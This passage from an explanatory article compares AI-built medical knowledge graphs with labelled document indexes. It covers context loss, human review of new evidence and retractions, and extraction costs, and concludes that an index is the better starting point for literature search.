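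Short claims also lose context. "Remdesivir – treats – COVID-19" leaves out the distinction between severe and critical illness, which WHO's 2022 advice depended on. Adding fields to each claim helps, as does linking it to the original passage, which the influenza graph does. However, in a small trial of that system, one of five doctors found the right publication but not the passage.

Human approval takes time, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that some hospitals may not have the staff for it. The delay matters less if new evidence and retractions follow different rules. New evidence can wait in quarantine, because patients usually continue to receive established treatment in the meantime. A retraction should take effect at once and be reviewed by a person afterwards, because an operator can easily restore a claim that the software closed by mistake.

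### The cost, and whether a plain index would do

Building a graph can be expensive. Running the extraction prompt 50 times on each of MedKGent's ten million abstracts would take about 500 million runs, and the researchers used 48 graphics processors. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (2026) also warns that graphs are costly to curate and may lag behind clinical knowledge. Receipts add little to the cost, at about $0.30 for Choudhary's 300 abstracts, or about $10,000 for ten million at the same rate. The larger expense is the time people spend checking claims and reviewing changes.

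An ordinary document index is a cheaper alternative. Gavrilova and Galli (2026) propose one for dentistry in *From reviews to real-time* but have not tested it. Their software would search a continuously updated collection for each question and cite the passages it used. If the operator also stored each passage's source status, validity dates and a link to any replacement, such an index could carry out the first three steps of the procedure above. It would also keep the original wording, including dose and patient group.

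A document index also has less to clean up after a retraction. In Choudhary's experiment, most of the unsupported results were links and summaries that the graph-building software had created. A system that stores only documents and writes each answer from scratch keeps no links or summaries of its own. It would still contain published reviews that had counted a retracted trial, as the ivermectin reviews did, but a simple table of which reviews include which trials would identify them.

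No published study appears to compare how well a graph and a well-labelled index handle retracted or replaced findings. Until one does, the index is the better starting point for searching the literature. A graph is easier to justify for a few hundred official recommendations, because they change one at a time within a single document and are few enough for people to check.
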